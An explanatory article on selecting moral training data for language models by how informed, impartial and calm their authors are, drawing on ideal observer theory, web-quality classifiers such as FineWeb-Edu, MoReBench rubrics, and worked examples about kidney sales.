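# Filtering moral training data toward informed, impartial and reflective sources

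## What is being proposed, and what is an ideal judge?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text that people have written. That text contains many moral opinions, from sources such as advice columns, court judgments, sermons, philosophy papers and quarrels under news stories. A model trained on all of it picks up patterns of moral judgment from many people who knew little about their subject, had something to gain, or were angry when they wrote. One proposed remedy is to select moral texts by the quality of the writers' judgment, favouring writers who come closer to what philosophers call an ideal observer, or ideal judge. This is an imagined person with full information, no personal stake and a calm mind, whose reactions serve as the standard for moral judgment.

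Four hypothetical texts discuss whether the law should let people sell a kidney. A forum comment supports sales because its author believes a removed kidney grows back within a year. A blog post, also in favour, is by a broker who earns a commission on every transplant. In a furious post, someone whose brother sold a kidney and fell ill calls everyone in the trade a vulture and demands prison for the buyers. The fourth text is a long essay whose author reports what follow-up studies found about donors' health, describes the situations of a dialysis patient and a seller in debt, answers the best opposing argument, and concludes that sales should stay illegal.

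A filter modelled on the ideal judge would keep the essay and drop the rest, or at least give the essay more weight. The comment is not informed enough, the blog post is not impartial enough, and the enraged post is not calm enough. The essay's conclusion doesn't affect the choice. The filter would also have kept the essay if the same author, with the same care, had concluded in favour of a regulated market. Even in this small example the filter has a drawback, because the enraged author is the only one of the four who has seen up close what a sale did to a seller.

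### The ideal judge in philosophy

The best-known modern statement of the theory is Roderick Firth's article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). For Firth, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way, roughly with disapproval. Firth gave this observer six characteristics:

- Omniscience about non-ethical facts. The observer knows everything that one can know without already having settled a moral question, such as how often donors fall ill and what sellers do with the money.
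- Omnipercipience, the power to picture all those facts vividly, including what they are like for the people who live through them.
- Disinterestedness. The observer has no interests tied to particular people, and so no brother, client or country to favour.
- Dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions that would sway the judgment.
- Consistency. Like cases get like reactions, today and next year.
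- Normality in every other respect. The observer is otherwise a human being.

The restriction to non-ethical facts keeps the definition from being circular. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that defining right acts as the ones approved by a being who knows all the moral facts would explain little. The definition is still demanding even with this restriction. Firth himself wrote that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God", and Ben-Moshe quotes this line in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as a sign that Firth had idealized too far.

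Richard Brandt's *Ethical Theory* (1959) offered a shorter formula, in which one thing is better than another if anyone who was fully informed and vividly imaginative about both, impartial, in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal would prefer it. The filter's three main conditions (full information, impartiality and calm reflection) are closer to Brandt's wording than to Firth's, and the difference matters for the calm condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), Firth's observer cannot feel any emotion, and critics have replied that a being without interests or feelings sounds indifferent, which gives little reason to trust its moral judgment. Brandt's condition allows feeling and excludes only agitation. A curator (the person, group or model that runs the filter) who applied Firth's condition literally would have to reject the kidney essay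 if its author admitted to pitying the patient on dialysis.

Philosophers also disagree about what the list should contain. Firth considered love and compassion but left them out because he thought that whatever they contribute to good judging comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that usually go with them. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, instead builds the whole observer around benevolence. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, states the common rationale that the traits should remove the flaws that most often spoil ordinary judgment, such as false beliefs, missing information and bias in one's own favour.

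Adam Smith described a more human figure in the eighteenth century, the impartial spectator. People imagine this spectator once they notice that the real bystanders judging them lack the facts or have a stake in the matter. Historians usually name David Hume as another forerunner, but Sayre-McCord (1994) rejects that reading in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*.

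### Does the ideal judge's reaction make an act right?

Philosophers have used the ideal judge in two ways. In some accounts, the judge's verdict makes an act right or wrong, as a court's verdict makes a defendant legally guilty. In others, the verdict is only evidence of whether the act is right or wrong, and like a witness's testimony, it can be mistaken.

In ideal observer theory proper, an act is right because an ideal observer would approve of it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, is explicit that the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. A moral realist, who holds that acts are right or wrong however anyone reacts to them, can still treat the ideal judge's reaction as the best possible evidence of which acts are right. Ben-Moshe prefers the first view but concedes that the case for it does not rule out the realist one. Taliaferro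 describes a more moderate version of the theory, on which inquiring into a moral question means aiming at impartiality, knowledge of the non-moral facts and a felt awareness of how things look to everyone involved. This version makes no claim about what "right" means.

A filter could serve any of these views, but the argument for it depends on the view. If the ideal judge's reaction makes an act right, a curator only has to show that the selected authors react more like that judge than other authors do. If the reaction is evidence that the act is right, the curator must also show that knowledge, impartiality and calm lead people towards the moral truth. That is plausible for kidney sales, where much depends on what happens to donors and patients. It is less plausible for disputes that would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts, such as whether a person's body is the kind of thing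 that may be sold.

Firth did not offer the theory as a method for making decisions. Cynthia Stark, whom Kawall quotes, notes that Firth never tells people to imitate the ideal observer when they deliberate. A rule for choosing documents therefore goes beyond the original theory. It assumes that real people can come close enough to the ideal for their judgments to be informative, an assumption Kawall defends.

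One requirement does carry over from the philosophy to the engineering, which is that the ideal judge must not be defined as whoever judges correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a theorist could end up with this definition. Worried that the observer might be cold and indifferent, the theorist adds compassion, then practical wisdom, until the observer is ideal because its judgments are correct, and correct judgments are whatever the observer would judge. Such a definition gives no guidance to anyone who does not already know the answers. A filter that defined good moral authors as those who reach good moral conclusions would have the same defect.

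### What a curator can do with a text

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, the developer uses example answers, ratings of the model's replies and written principles to shape the base model into an assistant.

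A source filter could be applied in pretraining or post-training, but its advocates mostly have pretraining in mind. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) cites research in which abilities such as moral reasoning and truthfulness emerge and stabilize before post-training begins, and other research in which post-training behaves like a thin layer that habits from pretraining can override. It also reports that written principles counteract those habits fairly well. This evidence is a reason to care about pretraining data, but it does not show that later training cannot correct what a model learned from that data.

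With any given text, a curator has three options. The simplest is to drop it, so that the model never sees it. Another is to upsample, which means making chosen texts a larger share of the data without removing the rest, usually by repeating them. If careful texts make up a share *p* of the collection and the curator shows each of them *k* times, their new share is

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

With the four kidney texts, all taken to be the same length, showing the essay four times raises its share from 25 percent to 57 percent. On the open web careful moral writing is much rarer. If it were one text in a thousand, the same fourfold repetition would lift it only to about 0.4 percent. A curator who wants careful writing to dominate must therefore either repeat it very heavily or drop a great deal of everything else. (A text's share of the data is also not the same thing as its influence on what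 the model later says about right and wrong, which only experiments can measure.)

The remaining option is to keep every text and label it with a short tag at the front, for instance one tag for careful reasoning and another for everything else. In training, the model learns what kind of writing follows each tag, and the developer can later supply the tag for the kind they want. Labelling is attractive here because a model may need to know what enraged or ignorant people believe, even if nobody wants it to judge as they do.

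All three operations need a rule for deciding which texts get the better treatment. A source filter sorts texts by the qualities of the author or of the reasoning, while a verdict filter sorts them by the moral conclusion they reach. Suppose a curator is convinced that kidney sales are wrong and keeps only the texts that oppose them. This verdict filter keeps the essay and the enraged post, and removes the broker's blog post and the mistaken comment. The source filter keeps only the essay. The two filters differ only on the enraged post, which reaches the curator's conclusion in a way that no ideal judge would.

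People who disagree about kidney sales might still agree to use the source filter, which is its appeal. That requires verdict-independent criteria, which someone can state and apply without knowing which side a text takes. A rough check is whether the essay's score would change if its last paragraph were cut. "Cites studies of donors' health" passes this check, but "shows proper respect for human dignity" probably does not, since the two sides disagree about what respect for dignity requires.

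### Learning from ordinary people instead

The main alternative to selecting good judges is to learn from everybody. The standard example is Delphi, a research model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, gathered largely from crowd workers in the United States, to predict what such people would say about a new case. Laukkonen and colleagues regard Delphi as a useful baseline for ethical intuition but criticise its reliance on a fairly homogeneous group.

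That criticism is a reason to use a wider sample, but a wider sample would fix only some of the faults in ordinary judgment. When a developer pools many opinions, errors that point in different directions tend to cancel. The broker gains from kidney sales and somebody else loses by them, so their biases may roughly offset each other. A false belief that most people hold does not cancel, however many people the developer asks. If half the population thought that kidneys grow back, a model trained to predict the population's moral judgments would reproduce the consequences of that mistake. The case for a source filter rests on errors like this, which point in the same direction across a whole society.

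Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended something closer to the pooled view. In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view" (The Singju Post, 2025). Fortune (2025) quoted the phrase in its report, and it has been associated with him since. He sounds more tentative in the transcript, where a moment earlier he had said "I don't want to say average" and had spoken of the collective moral view of the user base. His concern was less with accuracy than with imposing his own morality on the users OpenAI serves, many of whom hold views he does not share.

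OpenAI also does more than simple averaging, according to Altman. The base model learns from all of humanity, "good, bad", and the company then writes a model spec, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers about the spec and in the end "had to make some decisions".

An average also needs weights, and Altman did not say what they should be. Equal weight for every person, every user or every web page would give three different moralities, the last dominated by whoever writes most. A source filter is also a weighted average, with weights that depend on how well informed, impartial and calm an author is. The two proposals differ mainly in why they give someone weight. Altman's does so because people are entitled to a say in how a tool that serves them behaves. The filter favors some people because they are better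 placed to judge, and anyone who accepts that reason can no longer claim merely to reflect what humanity thinks.

Some scholars doubt that a blend of moral views is coherent. In 2026 Republic World's *To Make AI Morally Good, Tech Companies Are Turning to Religion* set Altman's remark beside objections from people who study religious traditions. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on the Meta Oversight Board, worried that AI tends to throw traditions together until it "makes sense of none of it". Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objected to the idea that one can extract a set of moral principles from a religion apart from the way its adherents live. Keane's objection also applies to a source filter that selects moral thought only when it is written as an argument.

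### Who proposes something close to the filter

No developer has announced a filter built expressly on the ideal judge. The closest proposal in the research literature is the data section of *Positive Alignment*, a paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want developers to add good material deliberately as well as remove toxic text. Developers would select "high-quality prosocial discourse", upsample ethical frameworks from many cultures so that no single group's outlook prevails (such as that of AI researchers in San Francisco), and write synthetic texts where good natural ones are scarce. The paper also calls for filters that can tell politeness from "genuine moral depth". The aim, almost the opposite of Altman's formula, is pretraining text that reflects people's aspirations rather than the statistical average of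 the web.

How far this is a source filter depends on whether it selects for moral depth or for "prosocial" discourse. Moral depth is a quality of reasoning, so an essay on either side of a question can have it. It is less clear whether "prosocial" describes the reasoning or the conclusion, because a curator deciding whether an argument for kidney markets is prosocial would be close to deciding whether kidney markets are good. The paper sets out a research agenda and states that it does not offer a full solution, so whoever builds the classifier will have to resolve this ambiguity.

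Laukkonen and colleagues name a more ambitious predecessor, coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under that scheme, a superintelligent machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to deliberate, and would act on the result. The idea clearly resembles that of the ideal judge. A source filter is much less ambitious because it only selects from what real people have written, without extrapolating what anyone would want. Laukkonen and colleagues distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scheme partly because they do not assume that idealized people would all reach the same conclusions.

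Ordinary Wisdom, a project outside the large laboratories, looks for moral training data in books. Michael Mainelli described it in *Ordinary Wisdom For Extraordinary Machines* (Mainelli, 2026), a speech to the World Technology Congress in April 2026. He called it "bonkers" to train on the whole internet and hope that values come along by osmosis. He said the project has more than 75,000 books by the greatest thinkers of all times and many cultures, and a set of ethical tests that range from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five) to agony-aunt letters and arbitration rulings. The team uses selections from the books to benchmark models on these tests, and is running simulations to find the smallest portfolios of books that would serve for training. The only result he gave was that Jane Austen always pulls the switch in the trolley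 problem. All of this is the project's own description of its work.

Austen, who died in 1817, left no opinion on trams, so the verdict comes from a model extrapolating from her novels. The example shows how much such a method requires of its sources. Greatness is also a different criterion from those that define an ideal judge. A celebrated author may have been partisan or furious, and an author from before modern surgery had no information about transplants, however wise their books are about debt and temptation. How the project picks its portfolios also matters. If it prefers books that lead a model to give approved answers on the ethical tests, it is selecting books by those answers, which makes it a verdict filter.

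## How can a text be scored for knowledge, impartiality and calm?

The idealizing conditions describe an author's state of mind, but a curator sees only the text. An author may know far more than the text shows, or may write calmly while angry. A source filter therefore relies on proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for qualities it can't measure directly.

### Knowledge

A fully informed text makes true factual claims and includes the facts that the moral question depends on. For kidney sales, those include how donors fare after surgery and how long patients wait. The most direct proxy is accuracy, which a language model can check by listing the non-moral claims in a text and comparing them with reference works. This would catch the forum comment about kidneys that grow back. It would be worse at detecting omissions, since a text can contain only true sentences and still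 leave out every donor who fell ill.

Citations are an easier proxy to measure, because a program can count them. They fail when the grader cannot open the sources and rewards the appearance of scholarship. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. Researchers who could consult the cited sources had picked the better answer in each pair, and four language models then judged the same pairs without that access. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied than the other's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win with the human judges and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the models. The humans also preferred answers with fewer citations overall.

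A citation can distort a model's judgment of even a single factual claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised the rate of wrong responses by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. With false claims, an invented citation made three models more accurate and three less accurate, and had no clear effect on the seventh. A curator therefore can't correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every text with footnotes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that padding answers with references did not sway GPT-4o-mini. Because the effect varies by model, it makes sense to test the one that will do the grading.

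Credentials have the same weakness. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o shifted its verdicts towards answers labelled "expert", although anyone can attach that label.

Routine cleaning may also delete citations before a moral filter runs. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) notes that the makers of C4, a widely used web dataset, removed markers such as "[1]". In the FinerWeb-10BT project, a model that labelled lines as clean or low-quality put 8,768 of 328,472 lines in a low-quality category for bibliographical references. A curator who wants to use citations has to score the texts before this cleaning.

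### Impartiality

An impartial text shows no sign of serving its author's interests and treats the affected parties evenly. A declaration of interests is one indication of whether the author has a stake. Commercial content is another, and a model can recognize it without any declaration. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, built small language models that label web documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias on a five-level scale. They used the models to audit Nemotron-CC, a training dataset that its makers had already sorted into quality tiers, and found heavily commercial documents and pure marketing even in the "high" tier. A high score for general quality evidently doesn't rule out commercial bias.

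A commercial-bias scale covers only commercial stakes, so it would miss an author who defends the conduct of their own country, church or family without selling anything. If the filter lowers the score of anyone who declares an interest, it drops texts by brokers who disclose their commission, while keeping texts by those who hide it.

Even treatment is easier to observe. A grader can check whether the text describes what happens to each party and whether it uses loaded words for only one of them. The grader can also swap the parties' roles and ask whether the argument would still hold. But graders may mistake equal space for impartiality. An essay on slavery that gave the slaveholder's financial loss as many paragraphs as the enslaved person's suffering would look balanced, but no ideal judge would weigh the two equally.

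### Calm reflection

The calm condition requires a text to be both unagitated and thoughtful. Agitation is usually judged by tone, and software can detect insults, threats and strings of capital letters fairly easily. Brandt's version of the ideal judge can have feelings, so a scorer based on it should not penalize expressions of grief or pity. But tone is little evidence of the quality of the thinking, since an official memo can recommend a cruel policy in a perfectly calm tone.

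Answered objections are better proxies for reflection, and so are signs of revision, such as a qualified claim, a dated correction or an author's account of changing their mind. Idahl and colleagues include a related property, "reasoning indicators", and ask graders to give credit for verbal and structural cues of argument. An author can supply these cues without reasoning carefully. For example, "critics may object" often introduces an objection that no serious critic holds.

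Objections also tend to come late in an essay, and many classifiers process only the beginning. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, used a model that reads at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly the first 400 words of an English text, and assumed that the opening of each document represented the whole. An essay that argues for kidney sales on its first page and against them on its second would be scored on the first page only.

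### The standard pipeline

Developers already filter web text for quality on a very large scale, and a moral filter would probably copy their method. The best-documented example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built in four steps and described in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

1. A large language model graded a sample against a written rubric. Llama 3 read 460,000 web pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion the page met. The developers told it to think of school-level teaching, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages.
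2. A small classifier learned to predict those grades. An existing model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple regression learned which numbers go with high grades. The developers used 410,000 pages for this and kept 50,000 aside for checking.
3. The classifier scored the whole corpus of 15 trillion tokens. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.
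4. A threshold decided what stayed. The developers rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

On the pages set aside for checking, the classifier's decisions reached an F1 score of 82 percent, a measure that falls when pages are wrongly kept or wrongly dropped. The decisions were compared with Llama's own grades, so the score measures how well the small model imitates the large one, not how well Llama graded.

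Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 on the six-point scale makes the collection about four times larger. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that 1.3 trillion tokens remain at a threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. The threshold of 3 removes about 92 percent of the text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a recent model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu.

The method works well for its original purpose. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on either filtered text or the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also made pages about education and history more common and pages about business, finance and law rarer. A moral filter that shifted topics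 in the same way would remove many discussions of debts, contracts and fair dealing.

A moral version would need at least two changes. First, the curator must find the texts that contain moral judgments, or the filter will discard recipes and repair manuals for lacking moral reflection. Second, knowledge, impartiality and calm need separate scores. Idahl and colleagues criticize single scores because a document can do well overall while failing badly on one dimension. The problem is worse for an ideal judge, whose qualities do not compensate for one another, so a propagandist who knows everything about a subject still fails on impartiality.

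### A rubric for moral texts

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of moral reasoning, is the nearest existing model for such a rubric. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for judging responses to 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. Most concern the reasoning, for instance whether a response identifies the relevant considerations and explains how they relate to one another.

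Chiu and colleagues also checked whether scores depended on the conclusion being argued for, a test any source filter should have to pass. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion and other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite one. The two sets scored almost the same, averaging 0.53 and 0.55. This is encouraging evidence that a rubric can score arguments without favoring a particular conclusion, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas with more than one defensible answer.

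Scores also depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined 11,450 of the criteria and judged that 44 percent were too closely tied to one line of argument. They had language models rewrite those criteria in more general terms and then rescored the same responses. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Every model averaged below 76 before the rewrite and above 84 afterwards, so with a pass mark of 80, the new wording would have moved all of them from failing to passing. Some of that rise may be because general criteria are easier to meet. Either way, a curator can't choose a threshold before settling the exact wording of the rubric.

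A short rubric for moral texts might award up to six points.

| Condition | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The facts on which the argument depends are accurate. | The text gives a fact that counts against its own conclusion, or admits that evidence is missing. |
| Impartiality | The text describes what the practice does to each group it affects. | It holds all parties to the same standard. |
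| Calm reflection | The text states an opposing argument that the other side would recognize as its own. | It answers that argument, or narrows its own claim in response. |

The grader would have to quote the sentence that earns each point, and to disregard the conclusion, the tone, the length, the number of citations and the author's title. A text would pass with four points, provided it had at least one for each condition. Here is a hypothetical paragraph to score:

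> People with kidney failure can spend years on dialysis, and some die before a kidney becomes available. If the law let healthy adults sell one, more patients would get a transplant. Opponents reply that only the poor would sell, and that someone in debt is not choosing freely. But the law already lets people in debt take dangerous jobs on fishing boats and building sites. An adult who understands the operation should be free to make this choice too.

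The paragraph gets one point for knowledge. Its claims about dialysis are accurate, but it includes neither evidence against its conclusion nor an acknowledgement that such evidence is missing. It also gets one point for impartiality. It applies a common standard by comparing sellers with other people who take risks for money, but it never describes what the operation does to the sellers. It gets both points for reflection because it states a real objection and replies to it. Its total is four, which is just enough to pass.

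The paragraph gives no support for its prediction that legal sales would lead to more transplants. A stricter grader would therefore withhold the first point for knowledge, and the paragraph would fail. Deleting the final sentence, which states the conclusion, would not change the score. The grader's own opinions probably have the most influence on the criterion about answering the objection, since a grader who already favours kidney sales may find the comparison with fishing boats more convincing.

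A model that applies such a rubric will also make mistakes. When Chiu and colleagues compared various models' grading with that of human experts, the best model, GPT-5, reached an F1 score of about 77 percent in its worst category. They also warn that longer responses tend to score higher on such tests because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Their paper therefore adds a second version of the score that corrects for length. Without a similar correction, a moral filter would favour a rambling essay over a wise two-paragraph letter.

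### Learning from good examples

Some developers give the classifier examples instead of grades. Messmer and colleagues collected up to 80,000 good texts in each language, added an equal number of random web pages, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. A curator of moral texts could do the same with admired essays. One would expect the filter to find more writing like those essays, and a stricter threshold to select texts closer to them.

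Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this expectation is often wrong. If the classifier does its job perfectly, the score of a text *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*HQ(*x*) / (*p*HQ(*x*) + *p*LQ(*x*)).

Here *p*HQ(*x*) is how common texts like *x* are in the high-quality set, and *p*LQ(*x*) is how common they are in the ordinary web data. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two (the likelihood ratio), so a text can score highly either because it is typical of the high-quality set or because it is very unusual on the web.

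Suppose thoughtful advice columns make up 10 percent of a curator's collection and 5 percent of moral writing on the web. Their score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.67. Philosophy journal articles make up only 1 percent of the collection, but they score about 0.99 because they make up just 0.01 percent of moral writing on the web. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter keeps the journal articles and drops all the advice columns, although the curator chose ten times as many columns as articles. The stricter threshold has made the selected texts less like the collection meant to guide the selection.

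Nait Saada and colleagues observed this effect. They trained models with 350 million parameters, very small by current standards, on web text filtered with several sets of high-quality texts and at many levels of strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. They also measured how well each model predicted the high-quality texts, which indicates how closely its training data resembled them. For every set except one made of the ARC-Easy questions, prediction first improved as strictness increased and then got worse. With two of the sets, strict filtering produced models that predicted the high-quality texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

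To find out why, they divided one high-quality set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In effect, the procedure also filtered the high-quality set, discounting the examples that looked most like the ordinary web.

Importance sampling instead aims to reproduce the whole mix of the high-quality set. The version that Nait Saada and colleagues tested sorts web documents into clusters and draws from each to match the proportions in the high-quality set. In the example above, it would aim for a selection with 10 percent advice columns. Models trained on data chosen this way predicted the high-quality texts better. But when the high-quality set was OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions and answers, they did worse on the science questions than models trained on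 data chosen by the classifier.

The better method for a moral curator depends on what the collection is for. If it is meant to represent good moral judgment fairly, importance sampling selects texts that stay closer to it. If it is only meant to help the filter recognize bad texts, the classifier may be better. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad data. In their experiments, the good texts least like the web also happened to be the most useful for science questions. But the moral essays least like the web may just be the most academic, and there is no obvious reason why they would show the best judgment.

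The classifier can also learn an irrelevant feature of the examples, such as their length. The texts in OpenOrca are short, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short web pages. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary web texts they used for contrast. A classifier trained on a collection of long moral essays could instead favor long texts.

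### When only the style changes

Style is a particular worry for a filter meant to detect calm. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, keeping all the facts, adding none and leaving the length roughly the same. They then scored the originals and the rewrites with three educational classifiers.

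All three gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the means for two classifiers from Nvidia's NemoCurator software rose by slightly more than 0.4. With a threshold of 3, restyling got just over 7 percent of documents past the first NemoCurator classifier, 6 percent past FineWeb-Edu and 5 percent past the second NemoCurator classifier. (These figures come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu.)

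One document, a chatty review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea, scored 0.52 in its original form and 2.76 as an encyclopedia entry about "a notable cup of tea". The second score rounds to 3, so the page would have entered the training data. The score of a lesson on binary code that was already well organized hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15.

Some of the increase is legitimate, because the FineWeb-Edu rubric explicitly gives points for coherent, well-organized writing, and rewriting can make a page more coherent. But some of the error seems to come from the grades the classifier was trained on. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 documents using the same rubric, with three students per document, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after restyling, so the gap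 may well be smaller on ordinary pages.

The furious post about the kidney trade is the moral filter's equivalent of the tea review. A rewriting tool could turn its abuse into "The author regards intermediaries in the kidney trade as predatory and advocates imprisonment for buyers." The new sentence is calm, but it contains no more knowledge or reflection than the original. Anyone with a chatbot can produce such a rewrite in seconds, and a filter that relied on tone would score it higher. Such a filter would also favour people who have learned to write formally, regardless of their judgment.

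### From educational to moral quality

Both studies concern educational quality, and neither measured how well a classifier detects impartiality or reflection, so their numbers don't transfer to a moral filter. For example, they don't show that restyling would get 6 percent of angry moral texts past a threshold. The likelihood-ratio result carries over better because it is a mathematical result about any classifier that learns from two contrasting sets, whatever they contain. It does not apply to a classifier that learns from rubric grades, as the FineWeb-Edu one does. The sensitivity to style probably carries over too, and may be worse for a moral filter, because educational value is largely visible in the text, while an author's impartiality depends partly on facts outside it.

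Moral texts may be easier to filter in one respect, because there are fewer of them to score. In the sample that Henriksson and colleagues used, 10 billion tokens came to about 15 million documents. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb contain about 22 billion documents. If one in a thousand is a piece of moral argument, careful or careless, the curator has about 22 million to grade. The largest model that Idahl and colleagues built accepts documents of up to 64,000 tokens, long enough for an essay and its answers to objections, and can label a million documents in about ten hours on a single H100 chip. A similar model could therefore grade the whole set in roughly 230 hours. A small classifier would still have to find the moral texts first, but it would not have to judge their quality.

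Idahl and colleagues have so far checked their labels only against another model's, Gemini 3 Pro, and have not tested whether training on the selected documents improves a model. Before using a moral grader, a curator could at least run two inexpensive tests on it. The first is to tell the grader to disregard tone, have it score an angry and a calm version of the same argument, and see how far the scores differ. The second is to repeat Chiu and colleagues' check with equally careful arguments for opposite conclusions, using several hundred pairs instead of 30 and including questions on which the curator has a firm opinion.

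## How close to an ideal judge can selection bring a model?

An author can get the top score on every condition and still know far less than an ideal judge. The case for a source filter therefore depends on whether people with partial knowledge can judge roughly as an ideal judge would. Kawall argues that they often can. We can predict how a bat will react to something without being able to echolocate, as long as we have a reliable way of working out what bats do. Likewise, a person can predict what an ideal observer would approve of without sharing the observer's standpoint. As people learn more about a case and notice what may be biasing them, their judgments "come to mirror" the observer's.

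Kawall was answering two doubts. Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who bases ethics on admirable people, holds that we can guess an ideal observer's response only to the extent that we think we are approaching its standpoint. Anyone can try to be impartial, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient. Sayre-McCord, speaking for Hume, adds that people who disagree about the effects of someone's character will therefore differ in their estimates of what the ideal observer would perceive. For example, a broker and a seller's brother who disagree about how the kidney trade affects sellers would each expect the ideal judge to agree with them. Sayre-McCord concedes in a note that this doesn't quite settle the matter, because everyone's best estimates might be close enough to resolve their conflicts.

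Kawall replies that moral knowledge requires reliability, not certainty. There is no reason to expect an ideal observer to judge a white lie by the weather on a distant planet, though it is conceivable. As evidence, Kawall cites the conduct of admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933 and knew the lives of the poor in detail. Day did not treat obscure facts as relevant, and it is hard to see what further information would have turned her against sheltering people. Kawall accepts that such people make mistakes. Some cases also depend on facts that nobody has, such as unforeseeable consequences or a skilled liar's motives, but every plausible moral theory has trouble with those cases.

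This is a good argument for everyday cases, where people can readily learn the relevant facts. It supports a filter less directly, because Kawall describes one person who learns more, while a filter changes which authors are included. A person who learns how donors fare after surgery still has the same upbringing, income and religion, but the authors a filter keeps may differ from those it removes in all three. The word "mirror" is also accurate only if ignorance and bias are the only things separating human judgment from the ideal.

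### A worked example

A simple model makes that assumption visible. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let a text's verdict on a practice be a number from 0 (total condemnation) to 10 (full approval), and let ignorance and partiality each run from 0 to 1. Then

verdict = ideal verdict + shared error + *a* × ignorance + *b* × partiality.

Suppose an ideal judge would rate a regulated kidney market at 8. All authors feel revulsion at operating on healthy people that the ideal judge would not feel, and this shared error lowers every verdict by 2 points. Ignorance, such as exaggerated fears for donors, lowers a verdict by up to 3 points, so *a* = −3. Partiality, such as that of dialysis companies that would lose patients, lowers it by up to 4 points, so *b* = −4. If average ignorance is 0.6 and average partiality is 0.5, the average verdict is 8 − 2 − 1.8 − 2 = 2.2.

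| | Shared error | Ignorance | Partiality | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Good filter | −2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Perfect filter | −2 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Good filter, but the retained authors share a larger error | −5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The good filter closes almost half the gap between the unfiltered average and the ideal. Even a perfect filter would get no further than 6, because selecting texts cannot remove the revulsion that all of them contain.

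In the last row, the filter reduces ignorance and partiality just as much, but the result is slightly worse than with no filter. This can happen if careful texts come from a narrow group with a mistake of its own, as educated writers in a slaveholding society might have had. The filter removes 2.8 points of error in this example, so it helps only if the retained writers' shared error exceeds everyone else's by less than 2.8 points.

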